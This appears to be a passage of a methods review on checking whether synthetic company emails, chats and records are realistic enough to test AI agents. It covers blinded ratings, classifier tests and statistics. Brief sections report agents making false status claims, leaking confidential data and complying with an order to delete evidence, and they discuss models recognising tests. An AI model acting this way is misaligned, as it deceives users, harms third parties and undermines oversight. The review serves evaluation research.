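# Methods for validating the realism of synthetic document and communication corpora

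## What a synthetic organizational corpus is and what counts as realistic

A synthetic organizational corpus is a generated collection of emails, chats, tickets, documents and their metadata that imitates the records of one organization. Researchers build these corpora to test search systems and, increasingly, AI agents, which are language models that read and change a company's data through software tools. For example, a tester might give an agent the mailbox and shared drive of a fictional firm, assign it an ordinary office task, and treat its behavior as evidence of how it would behave in a real firm. That inference depends on the synthetic records resembling real ones, and validating a corpus means checking that resemblance.

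*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models inside several invented companies with simulated versions of Slack, Jira, Zendesk, Google Drive and other business software, but no mailbox. In one task, the user asks for the status of a support ticket and tells the agent to look at two Slack channels first. The ticket system lists the ticket as solved, but the testers had planted messages in both channels saying it was open again. Sixteen of the 19 models reported it as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Over all 41 tasks, 918 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (40%) contained a violation, such as a false claim about a change or confidential data sent to the wrong audience. The paper then derives practices for teams that deploy agents in real companies.

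The 40% figure can't be applied directly to a real company, for two reasons. First, the testers chose tasks that invite misconduct, so the figure would not predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work even if every record were genuine. Second, the records are synthetic. A real support channel might hold months of half-finished conversations in which staff correct each other about tickets, and an agent that had read them might give two stray messages more or less weight.

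There is some evidence that such surroundings matter. *ANCHOR* (2026), an automated audit of agents that work at the command line, gave its auditing model tools to build a realistic working context, including made-up internal databases and communication systems. The overall harm and risk score rose from 82.1 to 85.9, and a measure of how far the agent went beyond explicit requests nearly doubled, from 29.6 to 55.2. Measured conduct therefore depends on context, but this comparison does not establish which of the two settings is closer to real use.

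### Contents, and the shortage of real data

Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly complete example in *AutoBuddy*. Their simulator uses a language model to expand a short company specification into a profile. It then creates employees with dated job histories, roles and access rights, and fills a graph with dated events such as experiments, transactions and reports. From the graph it produces each employee's mail, chat, calendar, files and business records as they would stand on a given day, with a language model writing the documents. The test world covers six months and holds 120 tasks for 44 employees, mixed with requests that someone has already answered, requests meant for colleagues, and background material. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise* (2026) reports that Era by Eon, the product behind the 40% figure, instead generates its text from seeded templates,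 which cannot reproduce the full range of style, ambiguity and error in human writing.

Testers use synthetic corpora because real company records are private, proprietary and subject to compliance rules (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026, *WINSYN*). *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from company documents, states that nobody can publish a real corpus of comparable scale and diversity without breaching confidentiality.

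Gizmodo reports that AI companies now buy the private records of failed firms, partly to build simulated offices for training agents. A press summary, *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), reports more than 150 deals by one broker and describes Google's $10 million purchase of the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a later court filing raised the email count to about 1.9 billion. A few buyers could therefore compare their synthetic corpora with very large real ones, but outside researchers could not repeat the comparison.

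### Realism for a purpose

A claim that a corpus is "realistic" should specify what the corpus is compared with and what it will be used for. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, argues that the quality of synthetic data can be judged only in relation to a particular purpose. More practical papers support this view. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recommends that evaluators define which aspects of the original data they want to preserve. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to synthetic data with formal privacy guarantees, gives the example of a table whose use depends on the chronological order of its rows. Good scores on the standard quality metrics are not enough for such a table because those metrics ignore that order.

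Realism is therefore a relation between a corpus, a reference and a purpose, and one can write it down. For a purpose u, list the measurable properties F(u) on which the result of the test depends, and set a tolerance δ_f for each property f. A synthetic corpus S is realistic with respect to a reference corpus R, for that purpose, if

|f(S) − f(R)| ≤ δ_f for every f in F(u).

A corpus for testing whether a search engine finds the latest version of a contract needs a believable revision history, but its prose can be flat. Testing whether an agent leaks salary data requires believable recipients and believable reasons to write to them. The difficulty is specifying F(u). An engineer can more or less list the relevant properties for a search engine, but nobody has a complete list for the conduct of a language-model agent, and a property that looks incidental, such as the tone of the chat or the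 share of junk mail, may change what the agent does.

Evaluation awareness, one of the properties on the list for agents, is a model's recognition that it is being tested and not used in earnest. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, showed 16 models ten messages from an invented bank whose chief executive has harmed a whistleblower and wants the messages about it deleted. In ten runs each, GPT 4.1 always complied and GPT 5.2 always tried to get help. Rivasseau warns that models sometimes know they are under evaluation, which could affect the results. Good conduct in such a scene might reflect how the model normally behaves, or it might be a response to an obvious test. The corpus can reveal the test, but so can the instructions, the tools or the melodrama of the plot. A model can also recognize a test without acting any differently.

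### The levels at which a corpus can fail

A single message can be unrealistic in its details. Language models reuse familiar patterns when they invent arbitrary values, and *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* reports timestamps that converge on numbers like 123456789, company names that are variants of "ACME", and figures more regular than real ones. A feature that reveals an item as synthetic in this way is called a tell.

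A thread can be unrealistic even when each message is fine by itself. According to the same benchmark, generated conversations are unrealistically focused, with few of the tangents, misunderstandings and interruptions of real Slack threads, and its emails lack the nested quotations that build up as people reply. Sutradhar and colleagues add what they call pragmatic realism, which concerns what a message or a silence does. For example, a "sounds good" sent to everyone commits the sender and closes the matter, and an unanswered email may also record a decision.

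The realism of a mailbox as a whole depends on how much mail it holds, how much of that mail is junk, and how much requires something from the owner. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal et al., 2026) tests agents on a mailbox of 65 messages. That may be enough to check whether an agent can create a folder and file mail in it, but it hardly tests whether an agent can find one obligation among thousands of irrelevant messages.

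A whole organization has regularities that no single mailbox shows, such as who writes to whom and how much of the traffic a few people or customers account for. Researchers call such a regularity a stylized fact when it recurs across many real organizations. A realistic corpus should also contain traces of conversations that nobody wrote down, since hallway talk is not preserved the way email is. Organizations differ from one another too, and *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* simulates only one technology company at one stage of growth, so even an accurate simulation would be a poor guide to a hospital.

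Consistency across documents matters at all of these levels. Timestamps or facts may contradict each other between documents, which Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge*, attributes to fabrication by the generating models. Sutradhar and colleagues had to repair project descriptions that referred to events still in the future. Perfect agreement would also be unrealistic, because real companies reverse decisions and leave outdated pages standing. Sutradhar and colleagues therefore allow a later document to contradict an earlier one if the record also shows the reversal.

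Success at one level of realism does little to ensure success at the next, and builders choose which levels to focus on. Sutradhar and colleagues say that their pipeline focuses on causal structure and consistency and does not explicitly account for statistical or pragmatic realism.

### The real corpora used as references

A reference corpus is the real collection that researchers compare with a synthetic one. The usual choice is the email of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt after a large accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released the emails during its investigation, on March 26, 2003 according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*. According to *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026), the original release contained about 1.5 million emails, and researchers still use it because employees of a real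 company wrote the messages in the course of their work and anyone may download them.

"Enron" refers to a family of datasets. The catalog entry for the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes about half a million messages from about 150 users, mostly senior managers, without attachments and with some messages deleted at the request of employees. The curators also replaced invalid addresses with made-up ones. EDRM, an electronic-discovery group, issued three versions, two of which are no longer available because they still contained personal information. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang (2004) began with 619,446 messages and kept 200,399 after removing software-generated folders, many of them full of duplicates. A comparison with Enron therefore means little unless the version is specified, because a generator tuned to match the uncleaned version would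 reproduce those folders and duplicates.

Enron's limits as a reference go beyond cleaning. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) needed new emails that would blend in with the collection, so it asked a model for the internal mail of a large energy company from 1998 to 2002. A match with Enron shows roughly that a corpus resembles mail of that kind. Flynt calls the company a "pathological" organizational context. Language models have also probably been trained on the emails. The Pile, a large public training set, contains multiple copies of them. The Pythia models were trained on it, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), as were the GPT-Neo models, according to *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022). Those models are old, but the emails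 have stayed freely available, so later training sets likely include them too. A model asked to tell real mail from synthetic may therefore recognize the Enron emails rather than judge realism, and a generator may score well by repeating what it memorized. Deliberate borrowing from Enron has a similar effect. The mailbox in Singh and colleagues reproduces no Enron emails, but its owner has the name of a real Enron executive, "Vince Kaminski".

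The main alternative is the *Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015), which contains emails and attachments from 279 accounts at a defunct information technology company. Some of these accounts are shared mailboxes or meeting rooms. Users must sign two license agreements, which makes casual copying into training sets less likely. However, the collection covers only one company and has no support tickets, incident reports or customer records.

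Public mailing lists are open, dated, threaded and still active. But people who write to them know that strangers will read their messages, and they often share no employer, so the lists can help in judging whether threads are realistic but are little help in judging communication inside a firm. The lists also contain advertising. One message offered a Debian list contact details of technology buyers (Taylor, 2017), and another made much the same pitch to a W3C list (Scot). Removing such mail before a comparison makes the reference corpus cleaner than real mail. The Enron corpus also contains bulk mail. The largest thread that Klimt and Yang found in it consists of 1,124 nearly identical messages demanding that the company's chairman donate his proceeds from stock sales.

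### Distance, equivalence and the baseline

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For a real distribution P and a synthetic distribution Q,

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (fully separable). For example, 16,736 of the 30,091 threads that Klimt and Yang counted in Enron, or 56%, have exactly two messages; if only 20% of the threads in a synthetic corpus did, the distance would be at least 0.36.

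The total variation distance (TV) determines how accurately a discriminator can tell real items from synthetic ones. The discriminator can be a person, a trained classifier or a language model. Suppose it sees one item, equally likely to be real or synthetic, and answers "real" whenever event A occurs. It is right with probability ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)), and the best choice of A gives ½ + ½TV. In the example, a discriminator using thread length alone could be right 68% of the time.

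Small differences between real and synthetic messages become easier to detect as the number of messages grows. If a phrase occurs in 50% of real messages and 60% of synthetic ones, a judge who looks only for that phrase in one message is right 55% of the time. Given 100 independent messages, all real or all synthetic, a judge who counts the phrase is right about 84% of the time. An agent that reads a whole mailbox also sees many messages, so a test on single messages understates how well it could tell real from synthetic.

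Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that any difference is too small to matter. If a judge identifies the real item in 7 of 12 pairs, the result is not significantly different from guessing, but it is also compatible with a true accuracy of nearly 85%. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The tester states the largest tolerable difference in advance and declares equivalence only if the whole confidence interval (by convention the 90% interval) lies within that margin.

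In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) changed names, identifiers, record order and other irrelevant details in an invented company's records, then tested whether agents still handled permissions equally well, within a margin of 5 percentage points set in advance. The average success rate across six models changed by −1.0 points (90% interval −3.3 to +1.3), so the two versions count as equivalent on average. Only one of the six models met the criterion individually, and the result became inconclusive when a later analysis cut the study to nine tasks. Both versions of the records were synthetic, so the study tests robustness to these changes and does not measure the gap between synthetic and real records.

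Samples of real data also differ from each other, and a real-versus-real baseline is the score a method gives when it compares two of them. If a classifier can tell the mail of a company's lawyers from the mail of its traders 70% of the time, then a score of 70% for synthetic against real mail shows a difference no larger than the ordinary variation inside a firm. Comparing two random halves of one company's mail measures sampling noise, while comparing mail from two companies measures how much organizations differ. Because Enron and Avocado are the standard public collections, the second baseline may rest on a single pair of companies. Some evaluations have no real-versus-real baseline. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise*, for example, could not calibrate its detector on a large body of real enterprise records, because those records are the confidential data that its system is designed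 to avoid using.

To judge whether a corpus is realistic, evaluators ask people to rate items without knowing their origin, train classifiers to separate real from synthetic text, ask language models to do the same, and compare the corpus's statistics with those of a reference corpus. If they have no matching reference, they check whether the corpus follows known regularities and is internally consistent. They can also test whether systems score similarly on real and synthetic data, and whether agents behave similarly on both. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic tests of tool-using agents, combines statistical measures with a comparison of agent behavior. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the simulated environments used to train and test agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that methods for checking correctness are well established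 but that the evaluation of fidelity is under-researched.

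## Blinded human ratings

In a blinded rating study, people judge a mix of real and synthetic items without knowing each item's source. Raters can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, such as an odd tone or an implausible request, so the evaluator does not have to list in advance what makes a message realistic. The result depends heavily on who the raters are and how much they read.

*OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) used blinded human ratings to test synthetic workplace records. Its corpus simulates 160 organizations, with 2,126 meetings and the surrounding emails, slides and calendars. Raters saw two excerpts from meeting transcripts side by side, one real and one synthetic, and had to pick the synthetic one. They were right in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The raters did not see the emails or slides, so the result applies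 only to the transcripts, but an evaluator could use the same design for other kinds of document.

### Sampling and preparing the items

The evaluator first decides what counts as one item, which could be a message, a thread or a day of someone's mailbox. A program should then draw items at random from both corpora, since a builder who picks examples by hand will tend to pick good ones. Rare kinds of document, such as incident reports, may need stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the corpus into groups and draws a set number of items from each. The overall score must then weight each group by its share of the corpus. Otherwise a group that makes up 5% of the corpus but half of the sample would count for half of the score.

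Real and synthetic items should match in topic and length. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had a model write a counterpart to each human-written article using the same title and subtitle. For a company corpus, an evaluator might pair a real request for a budget figure with a synthetic one. Otherwise, raters may learn, for example, that every email about gas pipelines is real, and score well without judging realism.

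Next, the evaluator removes features that reveal an item's origin but have nothing to do with its realism. Porada and colleagues replaced speaker names with "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on, and told raters not to base their decisions on technical terms or project names alone. A study using the Enron emails would have to deal with the company's name and dates around 2001.

Evaluators can also remove too much. If they delete quoted replies and timestamps from both the real and the synthetic emails, raters cannot notice that the synthetic ones lack nested quotations or have timestamps that look invented. A workable rule is to remove what the archive or file format added and keep whatever an agent will see when it uses the finished corpus.

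The evaluator then shuffles the items and, if they appear in pairs, randomizes which side the synthetic one is on. Roughly equal numbers of real and synthetic items work best. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine writing. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed that mix, only about 46 concerned human writing, and a percentage based on 46 judgments has a margin of error of about 14 points. The study is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that people cannot tell the difference.

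A study also needs some items that attentive raters should catch. Without them, a score of 50% could mean that the corpus is good or that the raters clicked at random. Porada and colleagues discarded any session in which the rater failed one of two obvious attention checks. They also mixed in weaker synthetic transcripts, made without their usual step of revising each draft until it resembled a real meeting. Raters identified 43 of 54 of these (79.6%), so they could recognize poor synthetic text.

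### Forced choice and rating scales

In a forced-choice design, a rater sees a pair of items and must pick the synthetic one. The alternative is to show one item at a time and ask for a label ("real" or "synthetic") or a score. Labels and scores reflect both a rater's ability to see a difference and their general inclination to trust. For example, Loth and colleagues found that one group of participants gave low scores to everything, and another gave high scores to everything, regardless of origin. Forced choice largely cancels out these inclinations, because every rater must call exactly one item in each pair synthetic.

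Percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, assumes that each item gives the rater an impression of artificiality that varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average impression is higher by an amount d′ for synthetic items. In a forced choice, the rater compares two impressions and picks the stronger. The chances of a correct answer are

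forced choice: Φ(d′/√2)

single item, with the best cutoff: Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this model, the 56.3% in the meeting study corresponds to a d′ of about 0.23, and the same raters would be right only 54.5% of the time if they saw one excerpt at a time. The 79.6% for the weaker transcripts would fall to about 72%. A corpus can therefore look better simply because its builder chose the single-item design.

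Accuracy well below 50% is also evidence that raters can see a difference between real and synthetic items. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which compared ways of writing test prompts for chatbots, people found model-written requests for writing help more realistic than real ones. A rater who shared that view would usually pick the real item when asked to identify the synthetic one. The evaluator should therefore test whether accuracy is neither well above nor well below 50%.

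Rating scales let raters score separate features of a message, such as its wording and its timing. But if raters score only synthetic items, the study measures plausibility (whether items look acceptable) rather than indistinguishability (whether they look the same as real ones). If experts give a synthetic mailbox an average of 4.2 out of 5 for realism, real mail might have scored 4.8, because the experts would have recognized details that the generator missed, or 3.5, because real mail is full of half-sentences and references that outsiders can't follow. The 4.2 is hard to interpret unless the same experts also rate real mail in the same session.

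The right benchmark for synthetic items is the score that real items get, not the top of the scale, because even real items don't get full marks. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) asked 19 people how likely they would be to write each of 20 tweets that models had generated in their style, with two of their own real tweets mixed in. The instructions described all the tweets as AI-generated, so the participants were judging plausibility. Seven of the 19 failed to mark their own tweets as probably theirs, and the researchers excluded those seven participants as unreliable.

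### How many judgments a study needs

If raters are guessing, the observed accuracy over n independent judgments has a standard error of √(0.25/n), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. With 100 judgments the margin is 9.8 percentage points, so a result of exactly 50% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,070 judgments.

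An equivalence test requires its own sample-size calculation. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of showing that accuracy lies between 45% and 55%, if the raters are in fact guessing, needs about 860 independent judgments. A range of 47% to 53% requires about 2,400. The meeting study would not pass with either range, because the 90% interval around its 56.3% accuracy runs from about 52% to 61%. Porada and colleagues also state that raters detected the synthetic excerpts at a rate above chance (p = 0.016).

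They also call that p-value naive, because it treats all 378 judgments as independent when 24 people made them, about 16 each. Some people are better at the task than others, so 16 judgments from one person carry less information than 16 from different people. A common correction multiplies the required number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. The study does not report ρ. If it were 0.05, the 95% interval would widen from about 51–61% to about 50–63%, and the data would no longer clearly rule out guessing. They would also be compatible with a higher accuracy than before. With 20 judgments per rater and the same correlation, the 1,070 judgments become about 2,080, from 104 people.

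Repeated items cause the same problem, because some synthetic messages are easier to spot than others. If the detection rate varies between messages with a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with only 25 messages has a margin of error of about 8 points, however many people take part. An evaluator can account for both kinds of repetition by resampling whole raters and whole items when computing the interval.

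Having each rater judge more items is a poor way to reach these numbers. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Sessions of about 20 items, like those in the meeting study, end before that decline, and raters can do some of the early learning on a few practice items with feedback.

### Choosing raters and measuring their agreement

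*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether ordinary readers could tell human writing from machine writing. Many researchers at the time treated such readers' judgment as the gold standard for evaluating generated text. In the study, 780 crowd workers each judged five stories, news articles or recipes. They correctly identified the author as human or machine 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, and 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3. They called about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 test human, although half were. The workers gave contradictory reasons, with some citing spelling errors as a sign of a human author and others citing them as a sign of a machine.

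Clark and colleagues then gave new groups of workers one of three short trainings. Accuracy on GPT-3 rose to 52% with written advice, 53% with comparison of paired examples, and 55% with practice on three examples with explained answers. Only the practice significantly improved accuracy overall, and its effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Practice also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content rather than spelling or style, from 25% to 50%.

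The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between raters about the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Among the untrained workers, alpha was close to 0 for GPT-3. Raters facing truly indistinguishable texts can only guess, and guesses agree only by chance, so low agreement does not by itself show that raters are careless. Agreement on the control items, where there is a difference to detect, is a better check on the raters.

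The results of Russell and colleagues suggest that people who often use language models for writing are better raters than people who don't. Raters judged whether articles of up to 1,000 words were written by a human or a model, and explained each decision in a paragraph. Half the articles were human-written. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing were right about 52% of the time, though they were confident in their answers. Five people who often did were right about 94% of the time on the same articles, without any training. Over five rounds with 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once. In the last round, the researchers gave the model a guide to the clues these experts used and told it to avoid them, but the majority still classified all 60 articles correctly.

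Five people are too few to estimate how common this skill is. The researchers found the first through a near-perfect score and then looked for others with a similar background. Voting also magnifies individual skill. If five independent raters are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 99% of the time. The skill did not always carry over to a new model. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and none of the disguised ones, because this rater took informal language as a sign of a human author. Still, the study shows that text can fool ordinary readers and be obvious to others, so a pass means little without a description of the raters.

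The raters in the 2026 meeting study were professionals who work with meeting transcripts, and they did much worse than the five experts. That could be because their excerpts had only 150 to 300 words, because a model's habits are harder to spot in speech than in polished prose, or because the generation process had removed the obvious signs. The study does not separate these explanations or report how much the raters used language models themselves.

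Knowing a field is not enough to detect synthetic text in it. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) covers a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. Raters for a company corpus should therefore know both office correspondence and the typical features of text from current models. The evaluator can select them with a qualifying test on items of known origin, as long as the main study doesn't reuse those items.

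Raters hired online may also hand the work to a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two readers suspected that a model had written 17.9% of the answers in the main conditions of an online survey. If raters do the same, the evaluator measures an unknown model's judgment. Supervised sessions would reduce that risk.

### The Chimera expert study

*Chimera* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied expert ratings to synthetic company records. Language-model agents played the staff of a 20-person organization for a simulated month, in three versions: a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution. The resulting dataset, ChimeraLog, records ordinary work and 15 kinds of insider attack, such as source code theft. *Chimera* compared it with CERT, a widely used synthetic dataset with scripted behavior, and with TWOS, which records the real activity of university students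 during a five-day contest.

Five experts, each with at least five years of experience in security and AI, rated log snippets from three datasets, ChimeraLog, TWOS and CERT. Each expert rated 100 snippets per dataset in shuffled order, half from normal activity and half from attacks. The snippets covered logins, emails, web browsing and file operations. According to *Human Study Materials*, the team's published questionnaire, the experts scored statements on a five-point scale, such as whether they would believe a segment came from a real production environment. The average score was 4.20 for ChimeraLog, 4.25 for TWOS and 1.78 for CERT.

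The study gives good evidence that ChimeraLog is more plausible than CERT, whose messages contain text unrelated to office work, such as a passage about a ballet. The near tie with TWOS is harder to interpret. TWOS comes from a student contest, so a tie with it does not show that ChimeraLog resembles company records. The curators of TWOS also replaced names, numbers and times with random letters and digits, which makes its emails easy to recognize even when shuffled. ChimeraLog is recognizable too, since its sample records in the paper carry the user name "Chimera User" and addresses ending in "@mail.mail". The paper mentions shuffling but does not say that such features were removed. If the experts saw them, they could have known which dataset they were rating.

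The experts also never had to say which records were synthetic, so the study does not measure whether they could tell real and synthetic records apart. It does compare the plausibility of the two, which is better than rating synthetic records alone. With five raters and no equivalence margin, the 0.05-point difference can't establish that the datasets are equally realistic.

Yu and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 and take it as confirmation that the ratings are reliable. But an alpha computed over all three datasets can be high just because every expert gives CERT low scores. If each expert flipped a coin between 4 and 5 for every item from ChimeraLog and TWOS, and between 1 and 2 for every item from CERT, the experts would agree only by chance about which ChimeraLog records look more real. Yet with disagreement measured as the squared difference between scores, the observed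 disagreement (D_o) would be 0.5, the disagreement expected by chance (D_e) would be 4.5, and alpha would be 0.89. Separate alphas for each dataset would be more informative.

Emails make up about 30% of the application records in ChimeraLog, and the authors sampled each type of record in proportion to its size, so each expert probably saw only about 30 emails. The scores therefore measure the realism of activity logs more than that of correspondence.

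### What "human-validated" can mean

Builders sometimes describe a corpus as validated by humans when the humans checked something other than realism. Hamilton, Sun and colleagues (2026) released *CorporateBench*, a set of four synthetic companies with up to 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents, as a human-validated question-answering benchmark. According to the dataset's documentation, people verified the queries that extract the correct answers from the database of facts underlying each company. This makes errors in the answer key less likely, but it provides no evidence that the emails look like real ones, and the documentation reports no realism ratings.

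A validation described as "blind" does not always test realism. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated company records, describes a "blind human validation" in which three annotators reviewed 100 questions and answers without knowing whether a language model had accepted or rejected each one. They rejected 29, all of which the model had also rejected. Because the annotators were not blind to the origin of the records, this agreement supports the quality of the questions but does not show whether the records are realistic.

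### What raters miss

Raters who read a few items at a time cannot see most properties of the corpus as a whole. In the study by Porada and colleagues, each excerpt covered 5% to 10% of an average meeting, which runs to about 2,900 words. Some raters mentioned unusually clean changes of topic, but they could not have noticed that a decision disappeared between one meeting and the next, or that the accompanying emails contain no typos. Porada and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

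Repetition across documents is especially easy for raters to miss. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles that Russell and colleagues used and in 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single article that mentions an Emily is normal, and only one of the five experts noticed the pattern, although all had read dozens of articles. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) likewise found that generated social media posts could be individually plausible but still differ consistently from real posts as a set. In 2019 Hashimoto and colleagues proposed HUSE, a score that combines human ratings with the model's own probabilities, partly because human ratings alone can miss a lack of variety.

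Contradictions between distant documents are even harder for raters to catch. Suppose that two documents in a corpus of 10,000 give different dates for the same product launch. A rater who reads 100 documents chosen at random has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both. Raters also can't judge the timing of events from a single record. The experts in the Chimera study, for example, had to judge whether the frequency of events fitted a normal workday.

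Showing raters a whole thread, or a week of one person's mail, would expose more of these faults. But each judgment would take much longer, so a study with the same budget would have a wider margin of error. One compromise is to run a large forced-choice study on single messages and a small one on whole mailboxes, and report them separately.

Few raters know what another company's mail looks like, so most will compare a message with the mail at their own workplace and may reject a real email from a trading floor because it seems too rude. Employees of the company that supplied the reference corpus would know its habits, but they might recognize the real emails by remembering the events in them. Former employees of similar companies are probably a better choice, and the evaluator can check them by including real mail from a second company. If they call that mail synthetic as often as they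 do the generated mail, they are reacting to unfamiliarity.

In a corpus built from templates, an agent may react to patterns that human raters miss or tolerate. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, human readers ranked real prompts first 39.2% of the time and templated prompts, made by filling in fixed sentence patterns, 24.7% of the time. When language models ranked the prompts, the gap between the templated prompts and the top group was about twice as large. This doesn't make the models better judges of realism, because their top group was the model-written prompts, not the real ones.

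The accuracy of human raters gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and synthetic items, because another discriminator might use features the raters missed. Ippolito and colleagues found in 2020 that trained classifiers detected generated text most easily when it fooled people.

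## Classifiers trained to separate real from synthetic text

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new items into categories. To test a synthetic corpus, an evaluator trains a classifier on a mix of real and synthetic messages, then measures how often it correctly labels messages it was not trained on. A classifier can process far more messages than a panel of raters and can detect differences too slight for a person to notice, such as a small excess of common words. But training it requires a reference corpus of real messages, and its accuracy may come from differences unrelated to realism.

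### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the usual procedure. Applied to emails, it has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic emails and label each one.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside as held-out items.
3. Train the classifier on the rest.
4. Run it on the held-out emails and count the share it labels correctly.
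5. Compare that share with the 50% expected from guessing.

The held-out emails are necessary because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples. If the real and synthetic emails came from the same source, accuracy on n held-out emails would vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25/n).

Suppose a classifier labels 224 of 400 held-out emails correctly, or 56%. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the result is 2.4 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do this well less than 1% of the time. An evaluator can also estimate that probability with a permutation test, as *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) does. The evaluator shuffles the labels many times, repeats the test each time, and counts how often the accuracy is at least as high as the original.

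Small tests often miss real differences. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the chance of detecting a true accuracy of ½ + ε is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where z is 1.645 if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. With 400 held-out emails, a true accuracy of 56% produces a significant result about 78% of the time. With 100 it does so only about 33% of the time. Setting aside more emails for the test leaves fewer for training, however, and a poorly trained classifier has a lower accuracy to detect.

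The classifier can also help locate the differences between real and synthetic text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest examining the items it labels most confidently and the features that contribute most to its decisions. If the synthetic emails it recognizes most confidently all thank the reader for their patience, the evaluator has found a feature that distinguishes them from real ones. After removing that feature, the builder should train a new classifier, because the old one relied on it and will make the revised corpus look more realistic than it is.

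### From accuracy to distance

Like any discriminator, a classifier that answers "real" whenever event A occurs is right with probability ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)), where P and Q are the real and synthetic distributions. That difference can't exceed the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, then

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Discrepancy*, score text generators by 2a − 1, where a is a classifier's accuracy at separating real from generated sentences. They train a neural network on both kinds of sentence until its accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving, then compute the score on a third set. They acknowledge that the result is not the true distance but expect it to rank generators correctly.

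In the example with 56% accuracy, the distance is probably at least 0.12. Because of sampling error, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the classifier's true accuracy is above about 52%, which corresponds to a distance of at least 0.04. As with human raters, the result sets no upper limit on the distance. Another classifier might label 95% of the same emails correctly, which would raise the lower bound to 0.90. Testing on a million more emails would measure the first classifier's accuracy more precisely but wouldn't rule out a better classifier. An equivalence test can therefore show only that a particular classifier does hardly better than chance, not that the two corpora are nearly the same.

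For some detectors, researchers report the share of synthetic items caught at a fixed false-alarm rate (the share of real items wrongly flagged). Subtracting the second share from the first gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between the real and synthetic text distributions.

A variant called the propensity-score mean squared error (pMSE) uses the classifier's confidence instead of counting right and wrong answers. The propensity score p̂ᵢ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that item i is synthetic. If synthetic items make up a share c of the N items,

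pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)².

With equal numbers of real and synthetic items, pMSE is 0 if every item gets a score of 50% and 0.25 if every score is 0 or 1. Evaluators often compute pMSE on the same items they used for training. It is then above 0 even when both samples are real, because the classifier fits random noise. To correct for this, evaluators can divide pMSE by its average value after shuffling the labels. A ratio near 1 means the classifier found only noise. As with low accuracy, a low pMSE doesn't rule out differences that a stronger classifier might find.

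### The choice of classifier

Some popular classifiers miss very large differences. For example, suppose half the support tickets in a table are urgent and close quickly, and the other half are routine and close slowly. Shuffling the column of closing times leaves the number of urgent tickets and the number of slow tickets unchanged, but urgent tickets are now slow as often as routine ones.

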